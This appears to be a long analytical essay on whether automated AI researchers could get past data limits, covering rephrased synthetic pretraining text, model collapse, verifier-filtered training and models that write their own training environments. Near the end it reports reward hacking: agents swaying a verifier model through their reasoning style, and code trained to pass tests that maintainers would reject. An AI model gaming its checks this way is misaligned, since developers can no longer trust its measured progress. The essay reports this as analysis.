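An optimist can also reply that people could keep doing the open-ended part for now. Anthropic works in much this way, and METR found that its progress has roughly doubled in speed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, accepts that progress may be fast where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run. It doubts that this leads to an explosion, because the slowest part of the work limits the overall pace. If half of the work stays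 at human speed, making the other half a hundred times faster doesn't quite double the pace. Davidson expects the human share to shrink. That could happen with current algorithms, though perhaps only as fast as companies can build data for each research skill.

### Where the two views part

Both sides expect AI to need new discoveries, and Transformer describes their dispute as mostly about timing. The optimists think the world could start to change within months of AI automating its own research, while the sceptics say it would take five years, 20 years or longer. An efficient learning algorithm would answer most of the sceptics' arguments, but neither side can show how soon one will arrive. They also disagree on four points that researchers can already test.

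The wait for new data depends partly on how much more developers can get from the text they already have. Rewriting that text in more useful forms takes only computing power, so large gains from rewriting would mean less waiting on people. Reed's argument implies that, because rewriting commentary only produces more commentary, these gains should run out early in most fields.

The second question is whether models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models. Automated researchers would have to rely on that output for any technique that people have never written about. If errors build up from one generation to the next, companies will keep needing fresh human data, however good their AI is.

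Both sides agree that AI learns fast where a program can check the result, but they disagree about how much of the remaining work can be made checkable. AI reviewers caught many of the faults in the two rejected papers, which somewhat supports the optimists. Reed's SWE-bench example supports the sceptics, because it comes from software, where checking should be easiest.

Finally, Davidson and Reed disagree about how much someone has to observe in the world before training can start. Davidson thinks a few months of recording per job would be enough. Reed thinks the useful information appears only when companies put AI to work and see what goes wrong, and that the surrounding economy limits how fast they can do this.

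## How far models can stretch the text they are pretrained on

Progress in pretraining comes from better models and training methods or from better text. If most of it has come from better text, automated researchers will depend on finding or making more good text. An experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026 tried to separate the two. The researchers took a public model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and corpus. The 2019 recipe was that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the 2019 corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe was that of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and the 2025 corpus was UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered set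 of web pages.

The researchers compared these models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because each model had learned from different text, which made it unfair to compare how well they predicted text. They then worked out how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score with a newer recipe or corpus. With a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations per model, the newer corpora cut the compute by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

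The researchers found that the two gains were mostly independent. When they compared the test scores of all the combinations at about a third of that budget, adding one effect for the recipe to another for the corpus accounted for 88% of the variation. Measured in compute, upgrading both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. This is less than the product of the two separate gains, which is about 44 times. Anson Ho and colleagues have estimated that pretraining software improves about threefold each year, so the experiment probably missed much of the progress made at larger scales.

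The main reason to be careful with the result is that these models are small. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Developers have to choose a small model's text carefully because it can hold so little, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Very strict filtering can hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same text dozens of times. Many advances in model design do little for efficiency but stop large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

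Results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources including medical papers and patents, scored much lower than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because knowledge of patents doesn't help with easy quiz questions.

The experiment also covered only curation, the selection and cleaning of existing text. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection from a fixed stock can get. The experiment gives some support, at least for small models, to Davidson's suspicion that much algorithmic progress is really data progress, but past gains from curation don't show that data will keep improving.

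Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could run this kind of comparison themselves. They could train test models on different versions of a corpus, keep the better version and try again. This might greatly speed up progress in data for as long as better versions remain. Once filtering has picked out most of the good text, developers need new text, and models can write it.

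### From scratch or from a source

A developer can ask a model to write pretraining text from scratch, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used a model called Mixtral to write Cosmopedia, a collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. The knowledge in such text comes from the model that writes it, so developers want a large model, which is expensive to run. The model's mistakes and gaps in its knowledge also end up in the text.

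In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document in another form, for example by turning a web page about volcanoes into a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model only needs to be good at rewriting. Nvidia has rephrased about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written summaries of web pages with model-written textbooks. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, using a prompt of three short sentences. Test models averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks when trained with no synthetic text, 46.7% when trained on a mixture of web text and the summaries, and 47.1% when trained on a mixture of web text and Cosmopedia, the textbook dataset. Much of the benefit of model-written textbooks may therefore come from packing more information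 into each token, which summaries do for less money.

The team works for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, and its own rephrasing method, BeyondWeb, did better than either. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of a mixture containing BeyondWeb text matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public web corpus. That makes training 7.7 times faster, but the figure overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because RedPajama has had very little filtering and BeyondWeb starts from pages the company had already selected for quality. The speed-up over Nvidia's rephrased text, which also starts from selected pages, was 2.7 times.

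Maini and colleagues also tested whether synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text. Models trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, repeated twice, scored 45.5%, and models trained on 20 billion different tokens scored 46.2%. Having a generator continue the existing documents to make up the difference also gave 46.2%. Models trained with BeyondWeb text reached 50.4%, which the team describes as breaking through the "data wall". But doubling the real text had added only 0.7 points, so these models were hardly short of text. The result is better evidence that rephrasing improves text than that it can make up for a shortage.

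### What makes a rephrasing useful

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the choices involved in rephrasing one at a time and used the results to build an open dataset called FinePhrase. For each version, they rephrased about 10.5 billion tokens, mixed the result in equal parts with good web text, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The baseline, a model trained only on the well-filtered web corpus DCLM, scored 13.77.

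The prompt mattered most. Eight prompts from earlier projects gave scores between 11.81 and 14.58, and only one of them clearly beat DCLM. Four new prompts all beat DCLM. One asked for a worked maths problem, one for a table with a question about it, one for a list of frequently asked questions and one for a tutorial.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
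| Maths problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

When models trained on synthetic text alone, only the maths format still beat DCLM. Their scores fell most on tests of everyday language and common sense, probably because the generator's writing is less varied than the web's. Training only on model output also risks model collapse, the loss of quality or variety over repeated rounds. Every mixture from 10% to 90% synthetic text beat DCLM, and the best results came at 60% to 80%.

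Larger generators helped little. With the maths prompt, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced better training text (15.31) than the version with 27 billion (14.76). Niklaus and colleagues repeated the comparison with test models of up to 6.2 billion parameters and still found little gain from generators above 1 billion. Maini and colleagues found that gains levelled off at a somewhat larger size. Their score rose from 47.3% to 48.8% when they replaced a 1-billion-parameter generator with one of 3 billion, but only to 49.2% with 8 billion. The two results may differ because of the prompts, since Niklaus and colleagues also found that a complicated prompt, which told the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a smaller one.

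Model family made more difference than size. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, averaged 16.55 over the four new formats, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size averaged 14.49, even though Qwen 3 followed the instructions much better. In a sample of 1,000 maths outputs from each model, all of Qwen 3's had a separate problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

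Niklaus and colleagues blame template collapse, in which a generator's outputs become nearly uniform and give the next model little to learn. In the same sample, 115 of Qwen 3's outputs opened with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting, so variety may not be the whole explanation. An automated researcher that chose a generator by checking whether every output followed the instructions would have picked the worse one.

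Rephrasing can also make poor text useful for training. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model trained only on good web pages scored 11.82, and that replacing half of those pages with rephrased bad ones raised the score to 12.99. Training on bad pages without rephrasing gave a score of 8.83. Builders of web corpora discard most of the text they collect, so rephrasing could considerably increase the amount they can use, although Maini and colleagues found that rephrasing good pages still works slightly better.

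Some of these gains probably come from training on text full of questions and answers, which gives the model practice in the format of the tests. The table prompt raised scores by 18.72 points on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage, but lowered them on HellaSwag, where it picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend their dataset as a supplement to web text.

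### Why the gains level off

A better test of scarcity starts with very little text and unlimited computing power. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents for as long as training helped. That is about a thousandth of the text developers might use for even a small model. They measured the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, on other web pages. The best model without synthetic text reached a loss of 3.55. They then had Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rewrite each document 32 times as a Wikipedia-style article. Mixing these articles with the originals lowered the loss to 3.41.

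To find out how much real text that was worth, the researchers used a formula from earlier experiments, in which *D* is the amount of real text:

loss = 1.89 + 1.30/*D*^0.23

No amount of text removes the 1.89. Rephrasing cut the part above it from 1.66 to 1.52. Because that part shrinks so slowly as *D* grows, even a small cut is worth a lot of text:

(1.66/1.52)^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

Kim and colleagues give the figure as 1.48, presumably from losses with more decimal places. The model did as well as if it had trained on about 50% more real text, but this took about 18 times as much synthetic text as real text. Each article had 32 rewrites, which averaged 708 tokens, while the originals averaged 1,243.

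The gain had nearly stopped growing by 32 rewrites, most likely because all 32 contain the facts of the same document. The first few rewrites help the model separate the document's content from its wording, but later ones add less and less, and they usually leave out some of the original's detail. The model also reads the same real pages repeatedly until it starts to memorise them, after which more training makes its predictions worse.

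Kim and colleagues raised the limit by joining texts into much longer documents, which they call megadocs. In one version, they placed all the rewrites of a document before the original. This order works slightly better, perhaps because a model learns more from working out a detailed text from vaguer summaries than from summarising it. In the other version, they split the original into pieces and had Llama write short explanations between them, supplying the missing background and reasoning. With 32 generated texts per document, the first method was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much real data and the second to having 1.80 times as much.

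Most of the extra gain came from training for longer. With megadocs, the model could train on the real text 32 times before memorising it, compared with 16 times with ordinary rephrasing, and it ran for about five times as many steps. When the team used the training settings that suited ordinary rephrasing, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites. Part of the plateau therefore comes from weaknesses in training methods, which automated researchers could work on.

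The figure of 1.80 may be too high. Llama 3.1 had already learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, and its explanations could pass on some of that knowledge. In a real shortage, the model writing the explanations would have learned from the same limited text as the model trained on them. Kim and colleagues reply that a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more from the same synthetic text, which would be unexpected if the small model were merely catching up with Llama 3.1. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 trained on its own rewrites of 1.3 million tokens of articles. Its score on questions about the articles improved by 16.6%, while rereading the originals improved it by 3.5% at most. The 16.6% gain took 840 million tokens of rewrites, or nearly 650 for every original token.

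Even at face value, a gain of 1.80 times is modest compared with the growth in training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. If developers divided this growth evenly between larger models and more text, they would want about twice as much text each year, and megadocs would cover roughly nine months of growth. In a software intelligence explosion, with hardly any new chips, demand for text would not grow this fast, so a single gain of 1.8 times would last longer.

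These experiments do little to refute Reed's objection that rewriting commentary only produces more commentary. The gains run out, and none of the tests measured a practical skill that was missing from the source text. A model can turn a news story into a maths problem and gain some practice in arithmetic, but it can't turn the story into a record of how a chip engineer chose a machine's settings.

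### Six days of generation

Where rephrasing does help, it is fast, because nobody has to wait for an expert. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to generate FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or six days on 100 H100 chips. At the same speed, the 1,024 chips that trained Olmo 3 could do this in about 14 hours, and in a little over a week they could produce as many tokens as Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token corpus contains. Most of the speed comes from using a small generator. REWIRE, an earlier dataset, was generated with a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens.

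The six days don't include the experiments used to develop the recipe, in which the team generated more than a trillion tokens, enough for nearly a hundred versions of 10.5 billion tokens each. Generating a version took between 8 GPU-days and more than 15 GPU-months. Even if every version had taken only 8 GPU-days, generation alone would have used about 18,000 GPU-hours, more than the finished dataset took.

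The team also trained a test model for each version, using 64 chips at a time, and did 72 more training runs to check that the results weren't due to luck. Training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens should take 64 chips about two hours if they run at a third of their rated speed. By these rough estimates, a group with 1,024 chips could do all the generating and testing in about a week, even if the average version needed several times the minimum compute.

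People did the rest of the work. They wrote the prompts, built the software that ran the generator across many machines, chose what to test next, and read samples to find out why a well-behaved generator was producing poor training text. Automated researchers could do all of this. If it took people three months, automated researchers working fifty times faster would need about two days, and the week of computing would then be the main limit on speed. Adding researchers couldn't shorten that week much, because some experiments depend on earlier ones. Niklaus and colleagues, for example, needed to know which prompts worked best before they could test each family of generators with its best prompt.

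Automated researchers would also have to check that the recipe works for much larger models, and that could take longer than everything else. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a startup that trains coding models, found that "many things that improve tiny models don't improve big models". The largest test models in the two rephrasing studies had 6.2 and 8 billion parameters, while Magic is working towards models with trillions. Finding a mistake that shows up only at that size takes a large training run.

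Magic's recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, on unseen code and research papers with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes whose gains multiply together, in model design, the training algorithm, the training objective and data curation. It looks for gaps in its corpus by measuring its models on 167 subjects, such as particular software tools or fields of science. Automated researchers could track thousands of subjects and adjust the corpus to match, although the missing text would still have to exist somewhere.

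### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Recent figures from OpenAI might seem to show that developers have already found a way around the shortage of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's measurements of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This is the same quantity as the loss in the megadoc experiment, and lower is better.

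*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

These measurements don't show how much of the change comes from data. They plot loss against the date, so a larger training run, a better algorithm and a better corpus would all look the same. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. He also suggests that some of the gains may come from "fairly boring work" such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so a model trained on a larger share of code would do better on this test even without any new text.

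Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and had spare computing power to use. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects a backlog, and the pace should slow when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

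AI may also have contributed. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI's own discoveries. But this forecast is about algorithms, and it isn't evidence that AI has eased the shortage of text. OpenAI could settle much of the question by training one model with its current recipe on its 2024 corpus, and another with its 2024 recipe on its current corpus, as the researchers on Patel's website did with public recipes and corpora.

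Falling loss is also only one reason models improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time too, but he points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined scale of ability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, for which developers had to build tasks and checks as well as text.

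## Whether training on model-written data degrades later models

Rephrased text is one step removed from a human original. Automated researchers would take training data much further from human writing, because each model would write data for the next. Quality could fall with each generation as mistakes built up, a decline called model collapse.

### The experiments that started the worry

The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in July 2024. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen to language models once earlier models had written much of the web. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model every 64-token passage in the collection and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial collection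 of the same size, on which they trained the next model, and they repeated the process for nine generations.

The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on the articles and 34 after. Models trained on the artificial text scored 20 to 28 points worse than 34, though still far better than 115. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the real articles in every generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

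Rare material disappears first. Suppose that one passage in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and that a model which has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand passages. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those passages can't learn about the disease, and neither can later models trained the same way. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the outputs have little variety left and hardly resemble the original data. The team showed that a process like this one, if it never receives new data, eventually produces the same outcome every time.

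Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the popular fear of model collapse is overstated, partly because total collapse may be a very long way off. In this simple process, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before then.

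Rare material disappears much sooner. In the same process, an item that appears once in a large dataset has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations, and an item that appears ten times has about an 18% chance. Making the rest of the dataset larger doesn't change these odds, but they do depend on the assumption that developers throw away the old data after every generation.

### Replacing the data or keeping it

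The effect of throwing data away is easiest to see when the model is a single number. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average of some quantity and takes *n* measurements, each with a random error of variance σ². The first model is the average of these measurements, and its error has variance σ²/*n*. The model then generates *n* artificial measurements, scattered around its estimate as widely as the real ones were, and the researcher averages those to get the second model.

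If the artificial measurements replace the real ones, the second model has the first model's error plus a new random error of the same typical size. Every generation adds another. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and after *T* generations the variance is

*T* × σ²/*n*

The estimate wanders further and further from the truth, because nothing pulls it back.

Now suppose that the researcher keeps all the data, so that the *i*th model is the average of *i* batches. The older batches average out to the previous model's estimate. The newest batch is scattered around that same estimate, and its random error counts for only 1/*i* of the new average. The variance it adds is therefore 1/*i*² of σ²/*n*, and after *T* generations the total is

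(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*T*²) × σ²/*n*

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

| What each generation trains on | Variance of the error after *T* generations | With σ = 1, *n* = 100 and *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | *T* × σ²/*n* | 0.10 |
| Only synthetic data, with a bigger batch each time (*i* × *n* in generation *i*) | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*T*) × σ²/*n* | 0.029 |
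| The real data and every synthetic batch so far | (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*T*²) × σ²/*n* | 0.0155 |
| The first real batch, with no further training | σ²/*n* | 0.01 |
| *T* × *n* real measurements | σ²/(*T* × *n*) | 0.001 |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the result for accumulating data in linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. They also tested it on language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The starting data was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each generation, the newest model wrote a dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch, either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far.

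Replacing the data raised the loss of every model the researchers tried, while keeping it left the loss the same or lower. By the tenth generation of replacement, the smallest model was writing sentences such as "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When the researchers trained only on synthetic stories but made the dataset larger each time, the models still got worse, though more slowly, as predicted in the second line of the table. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also model-written, and "real" means only that it was the baseline for comparison.

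Keeping all the data worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues did this with models that generate faces, the error still rose slowly. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Keeping the data therefore limited the average error but did not fully preserve rare cases.

Accumulating model-written data also adds no information. In the table, the model that keeps everything for ten generations has a higher variance (0.0155) than the first model (0.01), which saw only the 100 real measurements. If each model wrote a million artificial measurements instead of 100, even replacing the data nine times would raise the variance only from 0.01 to 0.010009. A laboratory with plenty of chips could therefore prevent most of the deterioration, but no amount of generated data would bring the variance below 0.01.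 Ten times as many real measurements would reduce it to 0.001.

### Strong model collapse

Developers want more from their data than an error that stays within limits. They expect a model to keep improving as they add data, and mixing in model-written examples can prevent this. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied datasets in which a fixed share *p* of the examples is synthetic. If the synthetic examples are wrong on average by an amount *c*, pooling them with the real ones shifts the result by *p* × *c*, and adding more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce the shift. For linear regression with *d* adjustable numbers and *n* examples in total, the error is approximately

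σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

The first part of the error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second stays the same. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, but the model only stops improving and doesn't get worse. If σ, *d* and *c* are all 1 and one example in a hundred is synthetic, the second part is 0.0001. The first part falls to that level at 10,000 examples, and from there even unlimited data can only halve the total error.

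The team tested the idea on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which wrote synthetic children's stories to mix with the original ones. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from more training data. The researchers expected this to end in a plateau, but they observed only a delay. They also found that giving synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem when real data is plentiful, because the best weight is then close to zero.

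Schaeffer and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion, partly because they define collapse differently. They found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read on the subject. In one case, researchers had trained an image generator on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same chart and saw no collapse because the error had stopped rising. The ten-generation example in the table fits both readings, since the variance of 0.0155 is close to its upper limit but also about 15 times what the same amount of real data would give.

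The two papers also make different assumptions. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the share and quality of the synthetic data fixed while the dataset grows without limit, and they compare the result with an equally large set of real data. Schaeffer and colleagues describe what they think developers do. Real data accumulates, filters improve, and better models write better text, so *c* should shrink over time and the plateau should fall with it. Developers already have large collections of human text from before models wrote much of the web. A developer who has run out of real text has no equally large real dataset to use instead.

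The formula also counts every difference from the real data as an error, even a deliberate one like the rephrasing in FinePhrase, which improved benchmark scores in mixtures that ranged from 10% to 90% synthetic. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect synthetic data to make models lose some rare material, but they can't say how much or how fast.

Their assumptions look closer to practice for pretraining on the web, but they fit an automated laboratory less well when it trains models on its own discoveries. Davidson's paradigm tax arises because nobody has written about a new technique, so nearly all the text on it would be synthetic. If the model that writes the tutorials misunderstands the technique, every tutorial repeats the misunderstanding, and writing ten times as many doesn't help. Then *p* is close to 1, and *c* doesn't change until someone notices the mistake.

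Collapse can still happen when several models are used. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analysed groups of models that train on each other's output. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Whether that happens depends on which models learn from which. A model that learns only from another model can avoid collapse if the chain leads back to a stable source, such as natural data or a model that its developers have stopped updating. In one of their examples, a model learns from both a stable source and a model that trains only on its own output, and it collapses. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers would therefore have to know where each one's training data came from.

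### What a verifier adds

Developers usually have a verifier reject bad examples before they train on model-written data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when developers repeat this many times. In each round, a model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the researchers train the next model on only the accepted examples.

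The single-number model shows how this works. Suppose that the true average is 0 and that the first model's estimate is 0.10, a typical error for 100 measurements. The verifier has an estimate of its own, which it never reveals. It accepts any artificial measurement within 1.4 of that estimate, which is about 84% of them, and rejects the rest. The rejected measurements are mostly on the side away from the verifier's estimate, so the average of the accepted ones lies closer to it. With a cut-off of 1.4 and σ = 1, each round closes about half the gap. If the model generates enough measurements to make random error negligible, the estimates move like this:

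| Verifier's own estimate (the truth is 0) | Model at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0 |
| −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.035 | −0.058 | −0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.20 |

When the verifier is exactly right, the model keeps improving and ends up better than its 100 real measurements could make it. A verifier that errs in the same direction as the model, but by more, makes the model worse from the first round, as in the last row. With a verifier at −0.08, the model is almost perfect after one round, because it passes the true value on its way to the verifier's estimate. It then gets worse but still finishes slightly better than it started.

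Yi and colleagues proved the general version for linear regression. In a single round, filtering reduces the random error but adds some of the verifier's bias, so it helps if the reduction outweighs the added bias. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center" if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Without a verifier, the model has no such point to converge to, and a laboratory can at best limit the drift.

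They then tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and had it produce new ones. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the verifier. The researchers kept the top 10% of images of each digit, retrained the generator on those and repeated the process for 40 rounds. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. The best generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly.

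The verifier in the successful run had trained on all 60,000 real images, and its decisions passed on some of what it had learned, so the result doesn't show that 500 images can replace 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse. Even the strong verifier tended to reject the kinds of digits that were hardest for the generator to draw. This bias reduced variety, which Yi and colleagues give as one reason why progress stopped.

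They also ran a test on text, in which a 135-million-parameter language model wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The verifier measured how many words each summary shared with a human-written one and kept the best eighth. Over 15 rounds the model's scores rose and then levelled off, whereas without filtering they stayed near their starting point. But this verifier needed a human summary of every article, and a laboratory that had those summaries could train on them directly. The test therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that verification saves any human work.

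### How strict the verifier should be

The verifier's accuracy determines where the model ends up, but how much a round of training helps also depends on how strict the check is and how varied the model's answers are. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies these effects, again with linear regression. Its verifier measures each answer's error exactly and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold.

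They found that some randomness in the answers helps. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, a strict verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, and training on those teaches it little. If the answers vary more, the model sometimes produces one that is better than its usual answer, and the verifier keeps it. When the verifier's threshold is small compared with this randomness, each round multiplies the squared error left over from the first model by a factor proportional to the fourth power of the ratio of the threshold to the randomness. Halving the ratio makes the factor 16 times smaller. With a loose threshold, the original error takes many rounds to disappear.

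A strict check also takes more computing power, because the laboratory has to generate many answers for each one that passes. If one in a hundred passes, each training example requires generating a hundred answers, which matters a great deal when the stock of chips is fixed. A very strict check can even increase the error when developers update only some of a model's parameters, a common way to save computing power. With so few examples passing, errors in the frozen parameters have a larger effect on the ones being updated.

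Sheen and Zhou checked these results on a task where the model rates how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5. The model started with 2,048 human-rated pairs, then generated ratings for other pairs, and the verifier accepted those close enough to a human rating. Error was lowest when strictness and randomness were both moderate. Human ratings are inconsistent, so part of this effect may come from noise in the verifier. As in the summary experiment, the verifier relied on existing human answers.

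Experiments closer to practical training are more encouraging. Sheen and Zhou cite other groups' results, including work on large language models, in which a verified selection of synthetic examples did much better than unfiltered ones. In some settings, the verified selection also beat the full set of human-written examples.

### Where an automated laboratory would get new information

A model's output comes from its weights, its prompt and chance. If the prompt contains nothing new, training on that output can't give the next model a fact about the world that the first one lacked. New information has to come from a verifier or fresh observations. In the single-number example, someone still has to take 1,000 real measurements, for either the model or its verifier, to get the variance down to 0.001.

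A verifier can still save work, because checking an answer often takes much less knowledge than producing it, and one verifier can serve many generations of models. For a game with exact rules or a proof that a program can check, verification takes little computing power and makes almost no mistakes, so a model can improve for as long as the computing power lasts. Some observations are also quick to make. An automated laboratory can write tutorials on a new training technique, train a small model with the technique, and see whether it performs as the tutorials predict, all without waiting for a person.

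The regression results also leave out what a model can work out by thinking for longer, which is Davidson's way past the human-quality ceiling. The theory of model collapse does not rule this out, but the company has to know which of the long attempts succeeded, or the next model will learn from the failures as well.

Ordinary model collapse should therefore add little to the time it takes to build a dataset. A laboratory can keep its original data, record which model wrote each item, and generate new text from the original source instead of rewriting the previous generation's version. It can also generate extra examples of rare material. Automated researchers could do all of this quickly, without waiting for people.

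A biased verifier is a more serious problem, because the laboratory's own statistics can hide it. In Reed's software example, the bias is that automatic graders accept many solutions that the projects' maintainers would reject. Repeated training on the accepted solutions would produce code that gets better at passing the tests. In the single-number example with a verifier at −0.08, the verifier accepts a larger share of outputs each round, even while the model moves away from the truth.

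The damage also builds up with each round, so a laboratory that trains new models ten times as often reaches the harmful rounds ten times sooner. To detect the damage, it needs real observations that it has kept out of both the training data and the verifier, and it has to collect new ones whenever the work moves into an area the old ones don't cover.

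## Whether models can write their own training tasks

A training environment includes a verifier, so a model that builds environments has to write both the task and the check. If models could do both well, automated researchers would not have to wait for experts to build environments. In 2026 several teams showed that models can do this for some kinds of work at a few cents per task. For other kinds, AI companies were still buying millions of hours of expert labour.

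### What makes an environment usable

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the systems that build environments automatically and describes five parts that every environment has. If the agent is handling a customer's return, for example, the task is the customer's request together with the shop's return policy. A database holds the orders and changes as the agent acts. Tools let the agent look up an order or issue a refund. A program called a scaffold, or harness, shows the model what has happened so far and carries out the actions it chooses. The verifier compares the final database with the correct one, and may also score what the agent told the customer.

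The verifier needs the most care because of the danger of reward hacking. Checks that run a program, such as a software test or a database comparison, are hard to game. When no program can check the result, developers usually have a model score the work against a rubric, a list of criteria, which is easier to write but also easier to game. Zhang cites R2E-Gym, a set of software environments. Its builders found that the agents' style of reasoning swayed a verifier model that read their transcripts, instead of the model judging the code they had changed.

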